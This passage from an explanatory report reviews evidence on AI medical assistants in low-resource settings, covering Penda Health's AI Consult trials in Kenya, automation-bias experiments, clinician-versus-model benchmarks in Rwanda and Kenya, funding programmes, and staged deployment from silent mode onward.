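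The comparison may also have made the AI look less useful than it was. During the quality study, the share of visits in which the first AI response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. This suggests the first group learned to avoid common mistakes. The trial started four days later at the same company, so some officers in the trial's group without AI had probably just spent weeks learning from AI Consult. If they kept their new habits, the trial's two groups would have become more alike. Officers in the same clinic could also pass on what they had learned. The trial also introduced no new incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had actively encouraged its use in the quality study.

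The remaining possibility is that AI Consult does little for patients' health. The trial does not rule this out, and the results for specific conditions make it more plausible. The trial does make a large short-term effect, such as preventing two-thirds of treatment failures, unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to 1 more.

A more informative trial could focus on patients for whom decisions matter more, such as feverish infants or adults with very high blood pressure. It would need fewer patients, because bad outcomes would be more common, and could measure something specific, such as blood pressure after six months. The model also needs updating. GPT-4o was already behind the best models when the trial began, and Penda designed AI Consult so that it could switch models without rebuilding the rest of the system. Newer models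 would probably give better advice, but the benefit would still be hard to detect in patients with colds, who usually recover anyway, or in a two-week follow-up, which is too short to reveal some serious errors, such as a missed stroke.

### Trials in other countries

Physicians in Pakistan gained much more from an AI assistant, though they were tested on written cases. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in which 58 doctors, all trained to use language models, had 75 minutes to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. This group averaged 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for the others, and both groups took about the same time per case. LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researcher works, notes that Pakistan's shortage of specialists and heavy patient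 loads contribute to diagnostic errors.

An earlier American trial found almost no benefit. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Training may explain why the Pakistani doctors gained more, but their trial did not test this, because both groups had received it. The Pakistani doctors also had more room to improve, because without AI they scored far lower than the American doctors, although the cases may not have been equally hard. If an assistant helps most where clinicians have the least support, that is a good reason to try it in clinics with few doctors.

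In both trials, the model working alone scored higher than the doctors who used it. This does not show that it would do better alone in a clinic, because someone had already collected the important facts and written them into the cases. Collecting those facts is much of the work when the patient is a frightened child or cannot describe the pain.

*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on another randomised trial, which tested decisions about patient care rather than diagnosis. Physicians with a chatbot performed better than those without one, but they also spent more time on each case, and a clinic with a long queue may not have that time.

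A chatbot can instead talk to patients before they see the doctor. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many people see a specialist without first seeing a primary care doctor. PreA asked patients about their symptoms for about three and a half minutes, then gave the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the consultation.

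Consultations lasted an average of 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it. After subtracting the time specialists spent reading the reports, this saved a little over a minute per patient, or about half an hour in a shift of 28 patients. Patients who used PreA also rated ease of communication with the doctor higher, at an average of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the others. Staff help made no significant difference to either result.

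Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.7 out of 5 for coordinating care, compared with 1.7 for the usual reports. The usual reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so they were easy to improve on. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings. The trial's main outcomes were consultation time and people's experience of care, which do not show whether patients became healthier.

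Saving time could still matter a great deal where people wait for hours or go home unseen. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told NPR that he was most excited about AI's potential to improve access to care, which that trial did not study. AI Consult might reduce access if it slows clinicians down. In the quality study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without it. At those speeds, an officer seeing patients one after another would see about 29 in an eight-hour day with the AI and 37 without it. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may not last once clinicians are used to the tool. A clinic that adopts such an assistant should track both how many patients it sees each day and how well it treats them.

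## Do supervising clinicians and teachers catch the AI's errors?

At Penda's clinics, officers acted at least partly on more than half of the harmful advice that reviewers found. Yet much of the case for using AI in clinics assumes that a responsible human will catch a dangerous mistake before it reaches the patient. If that were so, even a potentially fatal error would be modest, because it would take only a moment to reject.

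How much a supervisor helps depends on three quantities:

errors that reach the person = AI's error rate × share of its errors that the human lets through + new errors caused by distraction or false alarms

Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 50 of 1,000 cases and the clinician lets through 20% of it, so ten dangerous errors reach patients. If false alarms distract the clinician into five new mistakes, the total is 15. If a busier clinician lets through 60% and makes the same five mistakes, the total is 35. A clinic should also do this calculation separately for the most severe errors, because a clinician could catch 90% of all errors and still miss most of the fatal ones if those are subtle.

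### Harmful advice in 1,469 consultations

The most direct evidence comes from the safety review by Agweyu and colleagues of consultations between July and September 2024. For each one, a Kenyan doctor compared the officer's first notes, the AI's response and the final notes. The AI's response contained harmful advice in 115 consultations. The most common problems were an unsuitable medicine (54) and failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis (37).

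Officers adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of these 115 consultations and partly in 42, for a total of 67 (58%). The first part of the formula is therefore 7.8% × 58%, or about 46 errors per 1,000 consultations. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patients harmed by the advice.

Useful advice had less effect. In 62% of all consultations, officers changed nothing in response to the AI. In 362 consultations, they kept a risky plan despite the AI's helpful guidance about it. In another 118, the AI's advice reduced a risk in the first notes. The abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all 118, but the detailed results show that it was fully removed in 67 and partly removed in 51.

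| | Acted on at least partly | Acted on fully |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice (115 consultations) | 67 (58%) | 25 (22%) |
| Helpful advice about an existing risk (480 consultations) | 118 (25%) | 67 (14%) |

Agweyu and colleagues give 22% for helpful advice instead of 25%, apparently because they divide by all 547 consultations with a safety concern in the first notes. With either figure, officers seem to have been more than twice as likely to act on harmful advice as on helpful advice, though the gap is much smaller for advice they adopted fully.

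This does not mean that officers preferred bad advice. Suppose an officer prescribes an antibiotic for a viral cold and leaves the plan unchanged after the AI responds. If the AI approved the plan, a reviewer can count that as adopting harmful advice. If the AI recommended dropping the antibiotic, the reviewer counts it as ignoring helpful advice. Most of the harms that the researchers classed as major were of the first kind, and an officer who never read the AI's answers would have "adopted" all of those.

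In such cases the AI did not introduce the mistake, but neither the AI nor the human caught it. The safety arrangement still failed, because it was supposed to let each correct the other.

Some of the AI's mistakes should have been easy to spot. It read "FGC" in one note as "female genital circumcision" when the officer meant "fair general condition", and it flagged an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Such mistakes can make officers less likely to take the AI's advice when it is right. Penda's clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not fit their clinics. Some also bypassed it when they felt sure of their own judgement, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*.

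### What officers did with red alerts

The later randomised trial at Penda used the automatic version of AI Consult, in which a red alert interrupts the officer. Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 of these alerts. The panel rated 91.8% as safe and appropriate, 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest as neutral. The trial's flow diagram shows what officers did with each kind of alert.

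| Panel's rating of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Officers at least partly followed 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts (60%), close to the 58% in the earlier review. With so few unsafe alerts, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 74%. If 350 of Penda's 1,000 daily visits each produced one red alert, about 15 alerts a day would be unsafe, and officers would act at least partly on about nine of them.

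Officers did distinguish somewhat between safe and unsafe alerts here, since they followed 78% of the safe ones at least partly. The earlier review found the opposite pattern, probably because harmful advice there often required no action. Following a red alert always means making a change, so it takes some effort whether the alert is right or wrong. But officers were about equally likely to fully follow safe alerts (20%) and unsafe ones (21%).

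The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about alerts unjustified. Most of these 716 decisions were to follow an alert partly (487), and the rest were to ignore it (214) or follow it fully (15). An officer who partly followed an alert might, for example, order the test it recommended but leave the unsuitable medicine in the plan. The panel worked from records, so it may have missed good reasons that officers did not write down, such as a patient being unable to afford the test.

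These 1,000 alerts do not show how officers respond when the AI wrongly finds no problem. In the earlier quality study, Korom and colleagues compared AI Consult's last verdict with physicians' ratings of the same visits. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last verdict on treatment was red, but also in 34% of visits where it was green. The colours were informative, but a green verdict was far from a guarantee of correct treatment, and a tired officer who sees one has little reason to look again.

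### Two deaths and the "left in red" rate

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the quality study, two of them about deaths. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had used AI Consult correctly. The details do not support the conclusion that two clinicians overrode its warnings.

One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. AI Consult generated several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the group without the AI, so the software recorded the alerts without showing them. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. This clinician had AI Consult, and its alerts recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. But the death happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet tracking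 whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

The AI might have helped the first patient who died. The second death suggests that a fault in the software around the model can make a safeguard fail. In three other reports, including one about a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy, AI Consult itself failed to suggest a safer course.

Penda tracked how clinicians responded to alerts using the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which AI Consult's final rating of any part of the visit was still red. At first the rate was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who could not, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda then had respected colleagues at each clinic coach the others, and it discussed real cases in which acting on an alert had improved care. It also told clinicians how their rates ranked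 against their colleagues' and taught them to write their notes before the patient left for the pharmacy. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

The improvement varied among clinicians. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates of visits ending in red had almost none. Those with the highest rates improved at first and then worsened, and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians had stopped paying attention.

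A low "left in red" rate shows that clinicians respond to alerts, which is useful when most alerts are right, but not that they notice the wrong ones. A clinician who follows every alert, including the unsafe ones, will have a very low rate. One who correctly rejects an alert may end the visit in red and drop in the ranking. Penda could reduce this problem by having a physician review a sample of rejected alerts and crediting clinicians for those they were right to reject.

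Too many alerts can also tire clinicians, which adds to the last term in the formula. In an early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, sometimes before the clinician had finished typing, which could produce a series of inappropriate pop-ups. Penda's engineers fixed that before release. They also found that clinicians began to ignore alerts if the software raised them for minor problems, so they allowed more gaps in a patient's history to pass without a red alert. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but lets more errors through.

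### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It is hard to measure in a clinic because nobody knows for certain which advice was wrong, so some researchers plant errors in the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage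 points.

Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the physicians did equally well on the rest, the difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

Automation bias does not explain all of this difference, because the physicians given bad advice also lost the benefit of good advice. Suppose a physician would score 60% alone on a difficult case and 90% with a correct recommendation. If the recommendation is wrong and the physician ignores it, the score is 60%, which is 30 points lower than with correct advice even though the physician was not misled. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the training helped, only that trained physicians could still be misled by bad advice.

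Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided the first problem by having 46 physicians in dermatology answer each question before they saw the AI's answer. The errors were also the AI's own. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

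The AI gave sources for its answers, and the physicians rated whether each source supported the answer. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 of these cases, while those who thought at least one source supported the AI kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because the AI had already persuaded them. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that citations alone will help people catch errors, because a relevant-looking citation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* cites an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which showing clinicians a visual explanation of biased AI advice did not stop the advice from lowering their accuracy.

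Pathologists did better in a large trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction in only 12. In a smaller experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. Across 560 judgements, AI advice led them to correct 29 wrong ones but abandon 38 right ones. Time pressure did not make them abandon right judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

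| Who checked the AI | Wrong advice that got through |
|---|---|
| Clinical officers, 2024 review | 58% (67 of 115), at least partly |
| Clinical officers, red alerts | 60% (25 of 42), at least partly |
| Physicians in dermatology who had first answered correctly | 35% (17 of 48) |
| Pathologists reading lung samples | 10% (12 of 120) |

The studies counted errors differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The range may partly reflect that a pathologist checks a single prediction against a slide, while a clinical officer may have to judge several paragraphs of advice about an illness that no test on site can confirm. The officer also has less training than a specialist. In Kano, health workers followed unhelpful suggestions almost as often as helpful ones.

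### Do supervisors lose the skills they need?

Clinicians who rely on AI for years may also become worse at noticing its errors. The main evidence is the 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in which the share of unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28% to 22%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres. It compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study did not randomise the examinations, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors might also have used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas.

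Other studies have not found the same loss. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors' skills did not change. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results reassuring. Penda's clinicians even seem to have learned from AI Consult's alerts.

AI may well teach some skills and weaken others. An alert that explains a mistake after the clinician has made a decision lets the clinician learn from it. Software that marks a growth before the doctor has looked for it may remove the need to practise looking. None of these studies tested whether doctors became worse at spotting the AI's errors, the skill supervision needs most. Clinics can partly monitor this by having staff handle a few cases a month without AI.

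### When teachers approve most of the drafts

In the Eedi trial, tutors sent about three in four of the AI's drafts with few or no edits. The rate could be this high because the drafts were good or because the tutors did not check them closely. The tutors changed the pace or tone of many other drafts, so they clearly read at least some of them with care.

The trial provides very little evidence of how well the tutors caught factual errors, because there were only five in 3,617 drafts. Even if the tutors had caught all five, they could still have been missing up to 45% of such errors, since someone who catches only 55% has about a 5% chance of catching five in a row. A tutor who approved every draft unread would have let through only five factual errors. It is also difficult to stay alert for a mistake that comes once in 720 messages, so an accurate AI is in one way harder to check.

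Ordinary teachers would have much less time than the tutors in the trial. If 30 pupils each send a message every two minutes, the AI drafts 15 replies a minute, which leaves the teacher four seconds for each. Having a teacher approve every reply at that speed would give little protection. The teacher could do more good by reading a few whole conversations after the lesson to find pupils who had misunderstood something. That would be too late to stop a bad reply to a child in distress, so the software needs to alert staff immediately to messages from distressed pupils.

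### Can better design and training improve checking?

Supporters of human supervision can reasonably reply that these results come from poor tools and unprepared users. Penda's experience partly supports them, because its alerts had little effect until the company made the software faster and coached its staff. But this is evidence only that clinicians can learn to accept good advice, which is easier than learning to reject bad advice.

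*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians' own scores on the cases were 7.6 percentage points higher than the others', with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

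This is the best evidence here that design can help, and a traffic light takes almost no time to read. The light may work less well outside an experiment. People had planted the errors, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. The models may well share a mistake that the AI makes by itself, and a green light would then make that mistake more persuasive. A natural next trial would use the AI's own errors and report separately how often physicians rejected good advice and how often they rejected bad advice.

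Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's advice is not enough by itself to catch the AI's errors, though it seems sensible because it gives them something to compare the advice with. The physicians in dermatology decided first and still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

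Before a clinic relies on its staff to catch the AI's errors, it can measure how well they do it. It could take 50 past cases, add a realistic error to the AI's advice in each, and mix them with several hundred cases where the advice is sound. Staff would review them all at their normal working speed in a training session, so no patient would be at risk. If they caught 40 of the 50 errors, they would have missed 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. From the sound cases, the clinic would learn how often staff reject good advice. A school could test its teachers the same way, using an AI tutor's drafts. Staff who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so they are likely to miss a larger share of errors in daily work.

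## What standard should medical AI meet where the alternative is little or no care?

If clinicians miss one in five of an assistant's errors, a city hospital with specialists on call might reasonably refuse to use it, while a health post with no doctor might still be better off with it. People who disagree about such cases are often comparing the AI with different things, such as a good doctor, the care patients get now, or the best care the same money could buy.

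### One assistant, three verdicts

Suppose a remote health post sees 100 children a year with an illness that could kill or disable them. An AI medical assistant would cost the post $5,000 a year. All the figures here are invented.

| Who or what treats the children | Treated correctly | Does the AI pass the comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Health worker with the AI | 60 | |
| A good doctor | 90 | No |
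| Health worker alone, as now | 50 | Yes |
| Health worker alone, with $5,000 more of medicines and tests | 65 | No |

The AI fails the last comparison only because of its price. If it cost $1,000, spending the same money on supplies might help three more children, while the AI would still help ten. The result also depends on what the post lacks, since a post that already has enough malaria tests would gain little from more.

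Medical AI should at least match present care, so that it doesn't leave patients worse off. A health ministry with a fixed budget also needs to know what else the money could do. If the AI would replace a doctor's visit, it should be compared with a good doctor, and AI can replace such visits even where doctors are scarce. In the Kano study, health workers would normally have referred most of the patients to a physician. If an assistant reassures a worker enough that they don't refer such a patient, the patient loses a doctor's opinion, and comparing the AI with the unaided worker would make it look better than it is.

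### Why compare with present care?

Sub-Saharan Africa has about one physician for every 3,300 people, compared with one for every 260 in the OECD. Nigeria had one doctor for every 2,500 people in 2016, according to the American Economic Association's *Improving local health care in developing countries* (2023). Even so, Sautmann and colleagues note that only a small proportion of Nigerian primary care patients see a physician. Most of the others don't have access to a good doctor.

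Reaching a clinic does not guarantee good treatment either. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), which announces a programme for African clinics, describes the quality of care as highly variable and a major driver of preventable deaths. Even at Penda, more than half of the visits without AI contained a treatment error. When errors are that common, an assistant with many faults could still improve care.

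Bill Gates, whose foundation funds much of this work, said in Rwanda in July 2026 that if things took their normal course, AI would stay in rich countries, which "would be a great injustice" (allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026)). On this view, waiting also does harm. If the health post above waited for an AI as good as a doctor, ten more children a year would go without the right treatment.

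### Models against clinicians in Rwanda and Kenya

The best-known comparison of AI with local clinicians comes from Rwanda. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Nurses accepted 5,609 questions. Fourteen general practitioners, six senior nurses and five language models wrote answers. Senior Rwandan doctors then used a scale of 1 to 5 to score the answers to about 500 questions on 11 aspects, including accuracy, possible harm and understanding of local conditions.

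All five models scored higher than the clinicians. Gemini-2 and GPT-4o did best, at about 4.5, and Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. When the questions were in Kinyarwanda, four of the models dropped by an average of 0.15 points but still scored higher than the clinicians. That average excludes the worst result, from Meditron-70B, which produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda.

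A model's answer cost about 0.35 US cents in English and 0.44 in Kinyarwanda, because the models split Kinyarwanda text into more pieces and providers charge by the piece. The researchers paid general practitioners $5.43 per answer and nurses $3.80, and think this is more than such answers would normally cost.

One health worker asked about a 52-year-old woman, weighing 38 kilograms, who had become distressed during a commemoration of the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The clinician suggested post-traumatic stress disorder and said she needed a psychiatrist. Gemini-2's answer included breathing exercises to calm her, a note that she might be malnourished, and a list of places that might help. This answer is more useful to somebody with no psychiatrist nearby, but it is several hundred words long, which is a lot to read beside a distressed patient.

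The raters seem to have liked long, well-organised answers. General practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important. They earned the same fee however much they wrote, so they had little reason to be thorough.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* found an even larger gap in Kenya. Physicians rated answers to 507 vignettes (short written cases) without being told who or what had written each answer.

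| Aspect (5 is best) | Kenyan clinicians | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Omits little of importance | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Any harm would be slight | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Harm is unlikely | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Contains little irrelevant material | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

Here too, the clinicians did about as well as the models at avoiding irrelevant material and did worst by comparison on omissions. Each model answer cost 0.8 to 1.7 cents, compared with $3.35 for a clinician's.

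The same Gates Foundation grant paid for both studies. The models are now old, and current ones would probably score at least as well.

### What the written questions leave out

Neither study compared AI with the care patients now receive. In the Rwandan study, the clinicians' answers simulated a telephone advice service that community health workers don't have. In training, the workers were asked to include what they had done or recommended, but nobody scored those plans. Scoring them would have allowed a comparison with present care, at least as the workers described it. The Rwandan results suggest that a model gives better written advice than a local doctor who replies briefly from a distance.

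The questions were also tidier than those in daily work. The health workers attended a one-day workshop on how to describe a case and recorded their questions in quiet places. Nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings (21%) for being incomplete, inaudible or in the wrong format. An assistant used in a village would have to deal with such questions too, including those that leave out an important fact.

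Each exchange ended after one answer. Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that real cases may need a longer conversation and that health workers might not follow the advice, as often happened in Kano.

High average scores also provide little information about rare, dangerous errors. Even if raters had found no dangerous answer to any of 506 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the rule of three. At that rate, if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question a day, they would get about 350 dangerous answers daily.

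Having people check the answers would cost far more than producing them. Rutunda and colleagues paid their raters $9.17 per assessment. Even at a tenth of that price, each check would cost about 200 times as much as producing an answer in Kinyarwanda, and checking one question per worker every working day would cost over $13 million a year.

### The case for caution

Critics of rapid adoption object that poor patients would bear the risk of products that nobody has properly tested on people like them. Vota (2026) reports in *Apply Now* that only four of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries. The Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu thinks AI could help narrow the gap between the primary care patients should receive and the care they get. But in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026), he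 warns that premature celebration could keep AI from reaching its potential.

Good advice is also of limited use without medicines, tests and people to refer patients to. Dawan Africa's opinion article *AI outperformed doctors on a medical exam* (2026) gives the example of an AI that tells a mother to consult a specialist when the nearest one is 400 kilometres away. If a health post has the right medicine for only half its patients, even perfect advice can get at most half of them treated.

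The same article argues that safety depends on the oversight, referral and accountability around the AI, which weak health systems lack. This weakens the case for accepting a lower standard in poor places. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists and senior doctors catch 90% of an assistant's dangerous errors, while staff at a health post catch 50%. With the same software, five times as many of these errors would reach patients at the post, so the post would need a more accurate assistant to be equally safe. Dawan Africa also points out that the companies responsible are abroad, where an injured patient may have little hope of redress.

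The final, political objection is that governments may feel less pressure to train and keep doctors if AI appears to handle routine cases. The timing makes this worry understandable. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, notes that the two organisations announced their programme about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. The worry is still a prediction, though, and a ministry might equally hire more health workers because AI had made each of them more useful.

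The money saved by rejecting AI would not pay for adequate care either. The Borgen Project's *AI Tools Outperform Clinicians in Rwanda Study* cites a World Bank estimate that universal health coverage needs about $60 per person a year in low-income countries, where governments and donors now spend about $17. For a clinic serving 10,000 people, the shortfall would be $430,000 a year.

### What the funders are doing

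The largest commitment to early use is Horizon 1000. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI promised $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, aiming to reach 1,000 clinics and their communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The tools are meant to help with patient intake, triage, referrals and follow-up, and to support health workers without replacing them, according to GeekWire.

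In September the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said the pilot would soon include other African countries (The Korea Times' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality, pledges $1 bil. for access* (2026)). The foundation also promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years. About 40% is for health, including decision support for frontline workers (Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*). The largest share of a separate $200 million partnership with Anthropic also goes to health in poorer countries (The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*).

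The main response to the lack of evidence is a $60 million fund called Evidence for AI in Health. Its backers, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, launched it in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa* (2026). According to J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative*, governments lack the information to decide with confidence which tools to adopt. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, runs the fund with the African Population and Health Research Center.

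The fund offers up to $1 million for studies of 3 to 12 months on topics such as safety and whether staff use the tool, and up to $3 million for studies of 12 to 24 months on patients' health, costs and fairness. Organisations based in the regions concerned must lead the work and receive at least 80% of the money. These requirements partly address the complaint that outsiders test products on poor patients.

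The Gates Foundation is therefore paying both to introduce AI quickly and to find out whether it works. That is reasonable if the results arrive in time to change the plans, but the schedule is tight. Applications for the first grants closed on 1 April 2026, so a 12-month study could not finish before April 2027. A 24-month study could not finish before 2028, the year Horizon 1000 is supposed to have reached all its clinics.

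Gates has acknowledged that he may be biased because he still has financial ties to the technology industry. The sociologist Jonathan Shaffer told the Associated Press that private foundations and companies, not democratic bodies, are largely directing these efforts. In the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (October 2026), Suzman writes that progress requires supporting governments as they set their own priorities.

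### Where the two sides part

Okumu and Suzman agree on more than it might seem. Todd Bishop's *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026) reports that Okumu wants AI to succeed, and that Suzman says its efficiencies cannot make up for the billions governments have cut from global health.

People disagree about how to count harm. In the first example, the AI raised the number of correctly treated children from 50 to 60. It might have done so by helping 15 children and misleading the health worker about five others whom the worker would otherwise have treated correctly. Someone who compares totals would approve of the net gain of ten, but someone who thinks a product must not injure people who would have been fine without it would object to the harm to those five. A study can report both the net gain and the number of children harmed in this way if, as in Kano, health workers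 write a plan before they see the AI's advice and then revise it. If the number harmed turned out to be close to zero, much of this disagreement would disappear.

The two sides also disagree about how AI would affect spending and staffing. Researchers could track spending, vacancies and the number of trained workers for several years in districts with and without AI. If staffing fell only in the districts with AI, that would support the critics' fear of displacement, while stable or rising staffing there would weaken it.

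The hardest standard for medical AI to meet may be the results of other uses of the same money, some of which have already worked. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which adding one physician to a public clinic in Nigeria improved both the quality of care and patients' outcomes. No trial of an AI medical assistant has yet clearly shown an improvement in patients' outcomes. In Rwanda, infant deaths have fallen since 2000 from 107 to 27 per 1,000 live births, and maternal deaths from 1,071 to 149 per 100,000. The prime minister credits health workers, infrastructure, digitalisation and an insurance scheme that covers about 89% of the population (KT Press' *Nsengiyumva to African Leaders* (2026)). Nearly all of this decline came before language models reached clinics, though it is impossible to tell from national figures which investment helped most.

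Horizon 1000's budget works out at $50,000 per clinic. At Penda's four cents a patient, that would pay for the model's advice in 1.25 million visits, so most of the budget is probably for things like equipment, training and technical support. A trial could randomly assign rural public clinics to get the AI programme, the same $50,000 to spend on staff, medicines and tests, or nothing extra until later. It would need to count deaths and serious illness, and include patients health workers decided not to refer.

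If the AI clinics did best, it would be hard to justify making other clinics wait until the AI matched a good doctor. If they did better than the clinics that got nothing extra but worse than those that got the cash, AI would improve on present care but would still be the wrong thing to buy first.

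## How should use be widened step by step?

A school or clinic that buys an AI system has to decide how much to let it do at first. The cautious course is to test the system on past cases, then run it in silent mode, where it works on current cases but the people making decisions never see its output. After that it can advise a professional, then draft work for a professional to approve, then act alone on a narrow list of tasks, and finally act more widely while people review a sample of its work. Mistakes can do more harm at each stage than at the one before, so the system should advance only when evidence from the current stage justifies it.

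### Tests on past cases

Testing an assistant on past cases is cheap and puts nobody at risk. A clinic can run it on 3,000 old consultations in a day and include rare illnesses that might otherwise take years to appear. But past cases can't show whether staff would read the advice, or how a patient would have answered a different question. The assistant should move to the next stage only if it makes few errors, and no dangerous ones, on the task it will be used for.

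Doctronic, an American company, uses AI to renew prescriptions in Utah under a temporary exemption from state rules. Its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But treating a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug. The American College of Physicians objects that a renewal request may be an important chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It would have been better to test the AI on a few hundred old renewal requests that doctors had refused.

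Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments in Utah, came closer to testing the right task. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, its chief medical advisor mentions more than 10,000 cases tested in advance. The company says its system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If both figures describe the same tests, there could have been almost 400 disagreements, and how serious they were matters more than the percentage.

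### Silent mode

For four months, village health teams in four districts of Uganda assessed fever cases while an AI interpreted the same cases, with its answers hidden from the teams. iAfrica reports very high agreement between the two. The main advantage of this design is that the teams could not have copied the AI's answers.

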